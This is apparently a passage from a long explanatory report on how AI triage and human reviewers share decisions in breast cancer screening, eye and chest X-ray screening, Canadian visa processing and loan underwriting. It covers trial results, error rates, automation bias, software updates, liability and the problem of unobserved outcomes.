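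Good triage explains why dropping second readings lost so few cancers, but not why the AI group found 76 more. Based on the meta-analysis, dropping that many second readings without software would have lost about twenty cancers. The score and the marks must have helped radiologists see cancers they would otherwise have missed. The trial can't separate their effects, because the AI group received both. Two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, combined AI with a single human reader and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come from different software, or from showing radiologists the AI's information while they were reading.

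A person still read every mammogram. Single readers found 36 cancers among women with scores of 1 to 9, 15% of all the cancers detected. They also recalled 114 women because of reported symptoms, such as a lump, which the program doesn't consider because it analyzes only images.

The other safeguard was the follow-up. The researchers could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if detection in the AI group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000, and they later used the cancer registry to look for cancers that screening had missed. They published the follow-up results in January 2026, three years after the last woman enrolled. A benefit office that halved its checks would need a control group and a similarly long follow-up to know as much about its own mistakes.

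Software can also direct extra effort to people the ordinary process has cleared. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whom AI rated as high-risk despite a normal mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan.

### Scans that no human reads

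If a hundred hours of reading yield one cancer, a programme might reasonably consider leaving those scans unread. Reading the scans with scores 1 to 7 led to 259 recalls, of which six found cancer. The other 253 women came in for tests and did not have cancer, and they made up 41% of all the false positives in the AI group up to that point. Without those readings, radiologists would have done about a third of the work that remained, and screening would have found 2.5% fewer cancers. Here f and M matter as much as wages, because each cancer found came with 42 false alarms. The programme would still need someone to deal with women who report a lump.

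*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes similar results from a Norwegian study that applied AI to 30,724 past examinations. Having the AI read first and pass only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this on current patients, 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, scans that Transpara rated as low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more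 per 1,000 women for one more cancer found. The higher overall detection rate could also hide cancers missed in the unread scans, because radiologists may have found more in the scans they did read.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The newer Spanish results weaken that conclusion somewhat, but one study without long-term follow-up is not enough to overturn it. The next large trial has a more cautious design than the Spanish one, because it tests software in place of the second reader only. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) gives its size as 700,000 women and 30 sites.

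Eye screening went further in 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. Regular checks prevent most of the vision loss if doctors find the damage in time. A staff member photographs the retina, and the software reports disease, no disease or insufficient image quality. In the 900-patient primary care trial that led to the authorisation, the software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

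*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of such software at a crowded clinic in Bangladesh over 105 clinic days. On 51 randomly assigned days, patients whom the AI cleared could go home, and only the others saw a specialist. On the other 54 days, every patient saw a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days, 40% more than the 1.14 on ordinary days.

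The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour under both arrangements. Of the 494 patients who had the AI examination on those days, 331 finished their visit with the software's result. Nearly all of the gain came from these 331, whose places with the specialists went to other diabetes patients. A clinic gains this way only if people are waiting to fill the places, and this one had far more demand than it could meet. The trial shows that more patients got an answer, but not that more got treatment, because doctors did not schedule more eye treatments per day. It involved only three specialists, and some of its authors, including Michael Abramoff, have ties to Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

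Judged against human graders' readings, the software caught 93.9% of the patients with disease that needed a referral and cleared 84.0% of those without it. At these rates, about six of the 331 patients who went home had such disease, and about 40% of those the software flagged did not. A specialist discovers the false alarms on the same day. In ordinary use nobody examines the patients the software cleared, so a clinic has to check a sample of them to learn about the misses.

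Claims for software that clears normal chest X-rays need more caution. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. On average, the software caught 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. But only two studies tested it on new X-rays as they arrived, and the larger one is by Vasilev's own group in Moscow. In that study, the software cleared 55% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, with no false alarms. If there were no false alarms, 45% of the X-rays from a general population would have been abnormal, but the review gives a range of 1% to 20% for chest X-rays. The lack of false alarms probably reflects how the researchers counted. In the other study, at a hospital in Singapore, the software cleared 5,989 X-rays, of which 299 (one in twenty)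 were abnormal.

The difference between one in twenty and one in a thousand has a lot to do with who is being screened. Software that misses the same share of abnormal scans will clear many more sick people in a hospital, where abnormalities are common, than in a programme for healthy people. A good safety record in a screening programme therefore doesn't show that the software would be safe in a hospital.

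### Reliance on the score

Radiologists who know the score may rely on it, and the designers of MASAI wanted them to do so to some extent. They expected a low score to make readers less inclined to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them look more carefully. Since false positives did not increase, Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias. Radiologists also declined to recall 61% of the women the program flagged, which shows that they were not automatically accepting its alarms.

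Neither finding rules out the opposite mistake, in which a reader only glances at a scan because it scored 2, and misses a tumour. The interval cancers are a better test. They did not increase overall, but fewer misses at high scores could hide more misses at low ones. There is one faint warning sign. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 older Norwegian examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Among those with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists had found 0.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.2 in MASAI. But the Norwegian women were older on average and had two readers each, and the MASAI rate is based on six cancers, too few to prove anything. A programme could test for this directly by hiding the score from readers in a random sample of cases.

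Radiologists can also trust software too little. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 British women to test AI as the second reader, with human readers settling disagreements. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some women who were diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screening. Most of the radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience, gained largely without such software. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance with time, as the capsule experiments would suggest.

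### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and finding them leads to needless treatment. A more sensitive method may just find more of these. Of the 76 additional cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, with three in each group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, therefore interprets the extra detection as a real benefit.

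The evidence is less reassuring when the invasive cancers are included. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade 1 tumours, which usually grow slowly. But radiologists in the AI group also found 16 cancers of the dangerous triple-negative type, against 6 with double reading. The higher sensitivity does not settle whether the additional cancers were harmful, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and every harmless cancer it finds raises that share.

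Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so would have appeared at a later screening, after the two years of follow-up, or never. If AI found them early, the same women should have fewer cancers than the control group in the next screening rounds. Until those cancers are counted, part of the benefit of the 29% increase in detection remains unproven.

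### Updates to the software

The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final results came out, so a programme that adopts the method today may well use a version that the trial did not test.

Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the Norwegian examinations. The newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, while the share of all scans with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. But 11 cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, and under the MASAI rules one radiologist instead of two would have read those women's scans. The newer version was no better at flagging interval cancers, which radiologists most need help with, as 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down.

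Even an unchanged version can score scans differently in different places. The manufacturer calibrated version 1.7 to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10. It did so for 10.1% of scans in Norway but only 7.2% in MASAI, where the women were younger and the X-ray machines came from another company. The same cut-off would therefore produce 40% more second readings in Norway than in MASAI. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms so they can run each new version on them, and they consider continuous monitoring essential.

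### Liability

Leaving a radiologist in charge of every recall also keeps the legal position familiar. Lång and colleagues, by contrast, describe using AI as a standalone reader as legally and ethically uncertain. The manufacturer of IDx-DR dealt with the legal uncertainty by contractually accepting liability in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional".

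Under the MASAI arrangement, a radiologist who reads a low-score scan alone is responsible for the result, even though the software's score is the reason there is no second reader who might have caught a mistake. The researchers had worried that anxious readers would protect themselves by sending more cases to consensus meetings, which would have reduced the saving. But the rates were nearly the same, with 3.8% of cases going to a meeting in the AI group and 3.7% under double reading.

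## Canadian visa applications with automatic approval and human refusal

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), like the MASAI researchers, uses software to decide how much human attention each case gets. The software sorts visitor visa applications into tiers and, in the simplest cases, approves part of the application. Only an officer can refuse an application.

### Officer rules and model rules

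Applicants must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility concerns the visit itself, for example whether the applicant can pay for the trip and will leave at the end of it. Admissibility concerns security and criminal records. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the software can approve eligibility in routine cases, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the software's finding on eligibility.

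Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on access-to-information documents, describes two sets of rules behind the first model, for applications from China. IRCC's Beijing office wrote the "officer rules", which run first. Bellissimo Law Group's brief to Parliament adds that officer rules send complex cases straight to an officer, so the model never processes them. The "model rules" come from machine learning. A program searches past applications for combinations of characteristics that reliably went with approval or refusal, then arranges them in a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that puts every applicant in exactly one group.

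The system sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity, and only the low tier gets automatic approval. In an invented example, the first question is whether Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, and the second is whether the applicant is travelling alone. If officers approved 99% of past applicants with a particular pair of answers, that pair can become a rule for approving eligibility.

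The table also includes the electronic travel authorisation, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. IRCC lists it among the tools in *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Application | Eligibility | Admissibility | Final approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, low complexity | Software | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Visitor visa, medium or high complexity | Officer | Officer | Officer | Officer |
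| Electronic travel authorisation, simple cases | Software | Software | Software | Officer |

IRCC began using models for China and India in 2018 and added one for all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined IRCC's own assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The reviewers praised the decision tree because people can follow its logic, but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. According to IRCC's assessment, officers see neither the rules nor the model's analysis. They should therefore be better protected against automation bias than the radiologists in MASAI, who saw the score, provided the officers can't guess the tier.

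### Who bears the errors

Canadian law does not require IRCC to have a person make each refusal. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows automated systems to make decisions. IRCC describes its use of these systems as "facilitative" and wants trained officers to remain accountable for every refusal.

Because only an officer can refuse a visa, a deserving applicant whom the software fails to classify as routine has to wait but can still be approved. If the software approves someone who should not have a visa, the state bears the harm, for example when the visitor doesn't leave. An agency that considered only its own losses would instead automate refusals and leave approvals to officers.

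Automatic approval can also prevent some human mistakes. Suppose the software approves 400 applicants, four of whom should not have a visa. Officers who examined all 400 might catch two of these, but if they wrongly refused 1% of the others, about four eligible people would be denied visas. Automation would then cause two more wrong approvals and prevent about four wrong refusals, in addition to any wages saved. The actual result depends on how often officers err in easy cases.

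IRCC would find it hard to learn how many approvals and refusals are wrong. It may discover a wrong approval when a visitor overstays, but a person who was wrongly refused can never show that they would have left Canada on time.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) sends some of the applications its software selects for automatic approval to full human review, to check that officers and the software reach consistent results. If IRCC picks these files at random and officers don't know which they are, they form a useful control group. But IRCC's parliamentary briefing *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives neither the percentage of files redirected nor how often officers disagree with the software.

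Even perfect agreement with officers would show only that the software decides as they do. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in the low approval rate for study permits among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen to 27%, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Officers decide study permits, and the visitor visa models are separate. But if officers have been too strict with visitors from one country, a model that learns from their decisions will find fewer safe patterns among those applicants and put fewer of them in the fast tier. IRCC says lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use, including for discriminatory effects. It keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

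### What "87% faster" covers

IRCC's most specific efficiency claim, made in the 2022 briefing, is that officers can assess non-complex files for eligibility 87% faster with the system. This could mean 87% less time per file or 87% more files per hour. An eligibility assessment that used to take five minutes would take 39 seconds under the first reading and two minutes and 40 seconds under the second.

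Under either interpretation, the figure applies only to the eligibility step for routine applications. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each application, including five on eligibility, and 30% of applications are routine. The system then saves 13% of the officer's total time under the first interpretation and 7% under the second.

IRCC spent about 15 million Canadian dollars on advanced analytics in the five fiscal years to 2021–22, mostly on salaries, hardware and software for its data warehouse. If an officer's hour costs 50 dollars, that money would pay for 300,000 hours. If the software saves over four minutes on each routine file, it would have to approve about four million files to recover the money. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of February 2026, IRCC says this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. That figure covers several programmes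 and includes applications that an officer then reviewed in full, so it doesn't show how many the software approved or how much time it saved.

The strategy also attributes shorter processing times to machine learning but gives no figures. The average wait for all applicants could fall even if many of them waited longer. For example, if everyone used to wait 100 days, and the routine half now waits 10 days and the other half 130, the average has fallen to 70 days. To show that waits are shorter for everyone, IRCC would have to publish waiting times for each tier and compare them with those of similar applicants outside the system.

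### The slower tiers

IRCC argues that automating routine work lets officers concentrate on complex cases. Applicants in the slower tiers benefit only if officers spend the saved time on their applications, but the department can also use that time elsewhere or employ fewer people. Moving2Canada (2026) reports that IRCC's staff fell by a fifth, from 13,910 in September 2023 to 11,148 in October 2025, while the backlog across its programmes stayed above a million applications. IRCC denies that the staff cuts are linked to AI tools.

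A second possible disadvantage is that officers become more suspicious. Suppose they used to refuse 20 of every 100 applicants, and the software now approves 40 whom officers would have approved anyway. Officers still refuse the same 20 people, but out of 60. Their refusal rate rises from one in five to one in three, and they may start to expect problems in every file. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also hides the model's analysis from them, which helps, but an officer who has to decide eligibility can guess that the software probably didn't approve it. IRCC makes this guess less certain by redirecting some routine files to full review, and redirecting more would make it less certain still.

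The refusal rate in the slower tiers could be higher simply because sorting has removed the easy approvals. Meurrens Law lists higher refusal rates among the concerns about the technology, but only a rise in refusals among comparable applicants would show that sorting harms them.

Since 2023, IRCC has also used its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse. The department uses these patterns to pick out incoming applications that may need verification. The tool's results don't go directly to the officers who decide individual cases, which should keep them from refusing someone just because of a match. Extra verification can still mean a longer wait for an honest applicant.

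Waiting for a visa can harm applicants even if they are eventually approved. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit and found people waiting for visas around weddings, job offers and births. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before her due date in November, after IRCC had already refused them once. Approving their visas in January would have been correct but too late. Only about 5% of the posts were specifically about visitor visas, and nobody outside IRCC knows which tier those applicants were in, so the posts don't show how much of the harm from delays comes from the sorting.

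### The Directive and its four levels

Canada has had rules for such systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and covers software that only assists an officer as well as software that decides alone. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum sets the impact level. The table combines the current scoring with the requirements in the 2023 version of the Directive.

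| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A human |

Level III also requires approval from the department's top official, and level IV from the Treasury Board itself.

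The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lets a department deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points. A system with 99 risk points, or 59%, would be at level III. The deduction brings it to 84 points, just under 50%, and so to level II, where no human has to take the final decision. Some safeguards reduce the harm from errors, but a consultation or a privacy assessment does not catch a wrong decision in an individual case. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the Secretariat instructs them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows less about its system can get a lower risk score.

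IRCC's visa system is at level II, so the Directive would not require an officer to make the final decision. The department rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes favourable decisions. That rating is reasonable for the automatic approvals but less convincing for applicants in the slower tiers, for whom a delay may be impossible to reverse.

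The Treasury Board has amended the Directive three times, in 2021, 2023 and June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 amendments widened its scope and added measures on bias testing, explanations and peer review. The June 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, and gave departments more space in the questionnaire to explain a system's effects.

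IRCC has published more of these assessments than any other federal department. It told Parliament in *Q-1772* (2023) that it had published seven by December 2023. The expert review of the visa system dates from 2018, before the Directive existed and more than three years before IRCC extended the system worldwide. According to the government's own record for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review does not cover everything in the Directive. The Directive also requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are, and the undefined figure of "87% faster" provides little of that information.

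### Refusals in under two minutes

Reserving refusals for humans protects applicants only if officers examine the evidence. In an interview with New Canadian Media, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cited internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also argued that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk, although she had seen such language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases.

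Much of the lawyers' criticism concerns Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC has used since 2018. It displays many applications in one spreadsheet, lets officers process them in batches and generates standard refusal notes. IRCC stresses that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The tool opens with a reminder to officers that it does not replace reading the documents. But a tool can reduce the attention officers give to applications by making refusals quicker to write, even if it does not recommend them. IRCC lists its impact assessment for Chinook as "in progress".

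One applicant in the Reddit posts had a four-hour layover in Canada and reported having 1,500 dollars for it. The officer refused his application, citing insufficient finances for the purpose of travel. The refusal letter doesn't show whether the officer overlooked the length of the stay or had another reason for doubt. Since July 2025, IRCC has sent officers' notes with some refusals, which makes such oversights easier to spot unless the notes are also standard text.

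In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), Justice Aylen of the Federal Court held that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process applications is not in itself unfair. But judges do overturn refusals with inadequate reasoning. Singh (2026), in *Canada Visa Refusal Overturned After Officer Ignored Key Evidence*, reports a September ruling that set aside a visitor visa refusal because the officer had not meaningfully addressed the evidence. The ruling follows the Supreme Court's standard in *Vavilov*, which requires decisions to be transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence. Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration told New Canadian Media that a boilerplate refusal fails that standard whether a person or a machine wrote it.

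IRCC says that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But court review is expensive, and it covers the refusal rather than the earlier sorting. According to the lawyer Yameena Ansari, applicants have no formal way to challenge their tier, and the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether automated sorting played a role.

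## Loan decisions by software and by loan officers

Lenders can see whether the applicants they accept repay, but not whether those they reject would have. Economists have used repayment records to compare software with human underwriters. In the largest such experiment, the software did better. Other studies suggest that people add value mainly when they have information the software lacks.

### How automated underwriting works

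Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to someone and on what terms. The software first collects data, such as the applicant's income, debts and credit history, and for a car loan the age and value of the car. It then estimates the probability p that the applicant will default (stop repaying), using a formula that the lender has fitted to past loans. If the lender earns G on a repaid loan and loses C on a default, lending is profitable on average when

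p < G / (G + C)

For example, if a lender gains 1,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 5,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of default is one in six, or about 17%. Since estimates of that chance are uncertain, the lender might let the software approve applicants below 12%, refuse those above 25% and send the rest to a human underwriter. *How automated decisioning can minimise your agency cost*, a page by the software vendor LendingMetrics, describes the same three-way division. The software may also set the interest rate. A higher rate increases the gain from a repaid loan, so the lender can accept more risk.

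### Car loans assigned at random

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared full automation with human underwriting at a large American car lender whose customers mostly have poor credit records. Customers apply through a car dealer, who sends the application to several lenders at once. Interested lenders bid, and the dealer takes the best bid. An underwriter decides whether to bid and at what interest rate, usually against three to ten rivals.

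Starting in 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software that did all the underwriting. Neither borrowers nor dealers knew about the experiment. It covered about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

| | Human underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% |
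| Loans in default | 23.5% | 21.9% |

The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. Profit is the present value of what the lender collects minus what it paid for the loan. It excludes the underwriters' wages, so any savings on staff would be additional. Part of the profit is a forecast because many loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019. Among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was almost as large, at 2.5 percentage points.

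Errors in loan decisions show up slowly in repayment. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, reports no difference in defaults after 12 or 18 months. After 36 months, the software's loans had 8.3% fewer defaults.

Part of the additional profit of about 480 dollars per loan came from borrowers paying higher interest. On an average loan of about 17,800 dollars over 69 months, the higher rate adds a little over 4 dollars a month, or roughly 300 dollars over the full term. Because many borrowers default or repay early, higher interest accounts for less than 300 dollars of the additional profit.

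The lender assigned applications to the software and the human underwriters at random, but the two ended up with different borrowers because each chose its own bids and won different auctions. Only about 7% of applications became loans. The human underwriters' borrowers had slightly higher credit scores on average but also more past bankruptcies. The lower default rate on the software's loans therefore reflects both its choices and its prices, and does not measure how well it would predict defaults among a fixed group of borrowers.

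### Commissions and complicated borrowers

Jansen and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. First, underwriters earned commissions, which gave them a reason to win auctions with cheap bids. Second, the lender's rules made such bids easier. Human underwriters sorted borrowers into risk tiers and charged everyone in a tier the same rate, while the software calculated risk from a regression equation, without tiers.

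The clearest evidence comes from a rule that underwriters needed an exception, and had to charge more, to lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters' loans clustered just below that line, and those borrowers were more likely to have been through a bankruptcy. According to Jansen and colleagues, the software's advantage in defaults within three years was 8 percentage points larger just below the line than for similar loans around it. The explanation fits less well with the fact that the software and the underwriters made about the same number of loans, since cheaper bids should win more auctions.

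The second explanation is that people struggle to combine many risk factors at once. In the appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the software's profit was 5.3 percentage points higher than the loan officers' for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 2.6 points higher for those with high scores and low debts. According to the published abstract, the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but these figures show some gap even for the borrowers who were safest by credit score and debt.

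The software's advantage was largest in hard cases, which is a problem for the usual form of triage, where people decide those cases. The underwriters mostly worked from the same forms as the software, though dealers sometimes told them more about a customer. Passing a hard case to a person makes more sense if that person can get information the software doesn't have.

The experiment also compared the software with underwriters who worked on commission and priced loans in tiers. The lender might have got some of the same gain by changing how it paid them or by giving them the equation.

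### A slider for credit limits

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to adjust a model's output. The lenders were suppliers that let other businesses pay for goods after delivery. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study one by one. A company called Credit2B used a neural network to rate each customer's chance of paying on time, and recommended a credit limit.

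At the end of November 2018, a random half of the 428 suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The others saw only the recommendation, though many could depart from it within their employer's rules. The experiment therefore compares two levels of human discretion, not human decisions with software decisions.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. The benefit depended on the customer:

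| Customers | Payment record with the slider |
|---|---|
| Private companies without social media accounts | Better |
| Private companies with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Publicly listed companies | No clear difference |
| Customers with many competing suppliers | Worse |

Human discretion helped where public information was scarce. A supplier that talks to a small customer every week may know that the customer will eventually pay, even if it pays late. For companies that publish accounts or run a Facebook page, the model did just as well without more human input.

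Suppliers facing competition may have had poor results because they chose to accept riskier customers to win business. Their orders rose 68% more than those of the other group. That is a surprisingly large effect for two months, and the order figures are partly based on customers' own projections. A model trained only to predict late payment cannot determine whether a possible sale is worth the risk.

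Two months is short for a credit experiment, given that the car lender's default gap took two years to appear. A payment a few days late is also much less serious than a loan that is never repaid. Costello and colleagues chose the customer groups after the experiment began, though they used an automated search for the groups with the largest effects to guard against picking convenient ones. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

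### Loan officers who overrule a refusal

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers made decisions alone until 2020 and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer offset high risks with high rates, and competition was pushing the company towards less familiar borrowers.

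The software now analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, as well as its amount, interest rate and term. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application. Officers approved all 18,490 loans in the study, although the software had recommended refusing 61% of them. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the software's terms.

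If that gain of 1,044 yuan is real, it easily pays for the meetings. At an assumed 100 yuan an hour, a meeting costs 50 yuan, so the gain would cover twenty meetings for each approved loan. But Chen and colleagues did not observe the profit on the software's terms. They had to assume, for example, that the company would have lent the money from refused applications to other borrowers at the average rate. Officers also approved credit limits 27% larger than the software's, for only 9% more profit. On these averages, the software's terms would have earned more per yuan of credit, which matters if the company has limited money to lend.

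The profit figures also don't show harm to borrowers. The company nearly always recovers at least the principal, partly by contacting the relatives and business associates of people who don't pay. A loan the borrower could not afford may therefore still count as a success.

Officers reduced the estimated profit in 43% of cases. They did better when they had learned something in conversation, such as whether a borrower's children would help to repay. This was associated with a gain of about 0.5% of the loan amount. They did worse with borrowers from their own home town (by 1.0%) and with borrowers who already had loans elsewhere (by 1.5%). Borrowers with other loans resemble the complicated borrowers in the car-loan experiment. Officers also did slightly worse at the busiest hours.

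In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, conversations with borrowers added more value and home-town ties did less damage. But officers' decisions about borrowers with other loans got worse, so better incentives alone evidently didn't teach them when to defer to the software. Officers who felt more responsible may have trusted their own judgement more.

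Explanations may help loan evaluators decide when to overrule an algorithm. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that these evaluators did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases, tending to step in when the factors contradicted each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without a significant rise in bad loans, while evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. In the review model, the explanations raised d, the chance of catching an error, without a matching rise in f, the chance of spoiling a correct decision.

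### Days saved and what they cost

The early evidence on speed comes from American mortgages. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, compared lenders that took applications entirely online with traditional lenders between 2010 and 2016. The online lenders processed applications 20% faster, saving about ten days according to Crowdfund Insider's *New York Federal Reserve*, and their loans did not default more often. The comparison included only six online lenders. Borrowers also chose which kind of lender to use, so those who applied online may have been easier to process or more likely to repay.

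The car-loan experiment avoided that problem and found a much smaller saving. The software cut the time between the sale of the car and the payment to the dealer by about half a day, out of roughly twelve days. Most of the wait evidently came from other steps, such as checking the borrower's information.

Lendbuzz, a car lender, advertises decisions in seconds instead of hours, with human underwriters handling exceptions and cases the model flags as uncertain. This is a marketing claim and covers only the decision. The Chinese lender replaced fully automated decisions with half-hour meetings, so it evidently did not put speed first.

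When conditions change, software can make the same mistake on many loans at once. In a 2025 paper, Khoei asks why many lenders still rely on human underwriters, and uses car loans from the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether people act as a safeguard when conditions differ from those in a model's training data. A model fitted to earlier years has no data on lockdowns, but an underwriter can read the news and ask what an applicant's employer is doing. Data from the separate car-loan experiment end before the pandemic, so they cannot show how that lender's software would have performed in such a shock.

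### The repayments nobody sees

All these repayment records lack outcomes for the applicants who were refused. A lender finds out if it approved someone who defaults, but it never finds out if it refused someone who would have repaid. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are in the data.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Thirty of the approved borrowers default. As in the earlier example, the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. The table shows two possibilities for the people it refused.

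| | Refused applicants are risky | Refused applicants are fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 600 approved | 30 | 30 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 200 | 40 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 200 | 360 |
| Result of lending to all 400 | loss of 800,000 dollars | gain of 160,000 dollars |

The lender's records are identical in both cases, with a default rate of 5%. That rate looks like good underwriting even if the lender has turned away 360 reliable borrowers and given up 160,000 dollars.

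Real lenders may refuse far more people than this. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company granted 53,367 of them and rejected 337,277. Of the loans it made, 8,644 defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2.2% if every rejected applicant had received a loan and repaid it, and 88.6% if none of them had repaid. The repayment data alone cannot narrow this range.

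Statisticians use "reject inference" to try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such method at a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. It concludes that the data are not enough to determine what the method is supposed to correct.

A simpler check is to run the lender's model on the applicants the lender refused, but this can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, did this for 264 refused applicants. The model rated none of them low-risk, which the study presents as a sign that the refusals were sound. But the model was trained only on approved applicants, and nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

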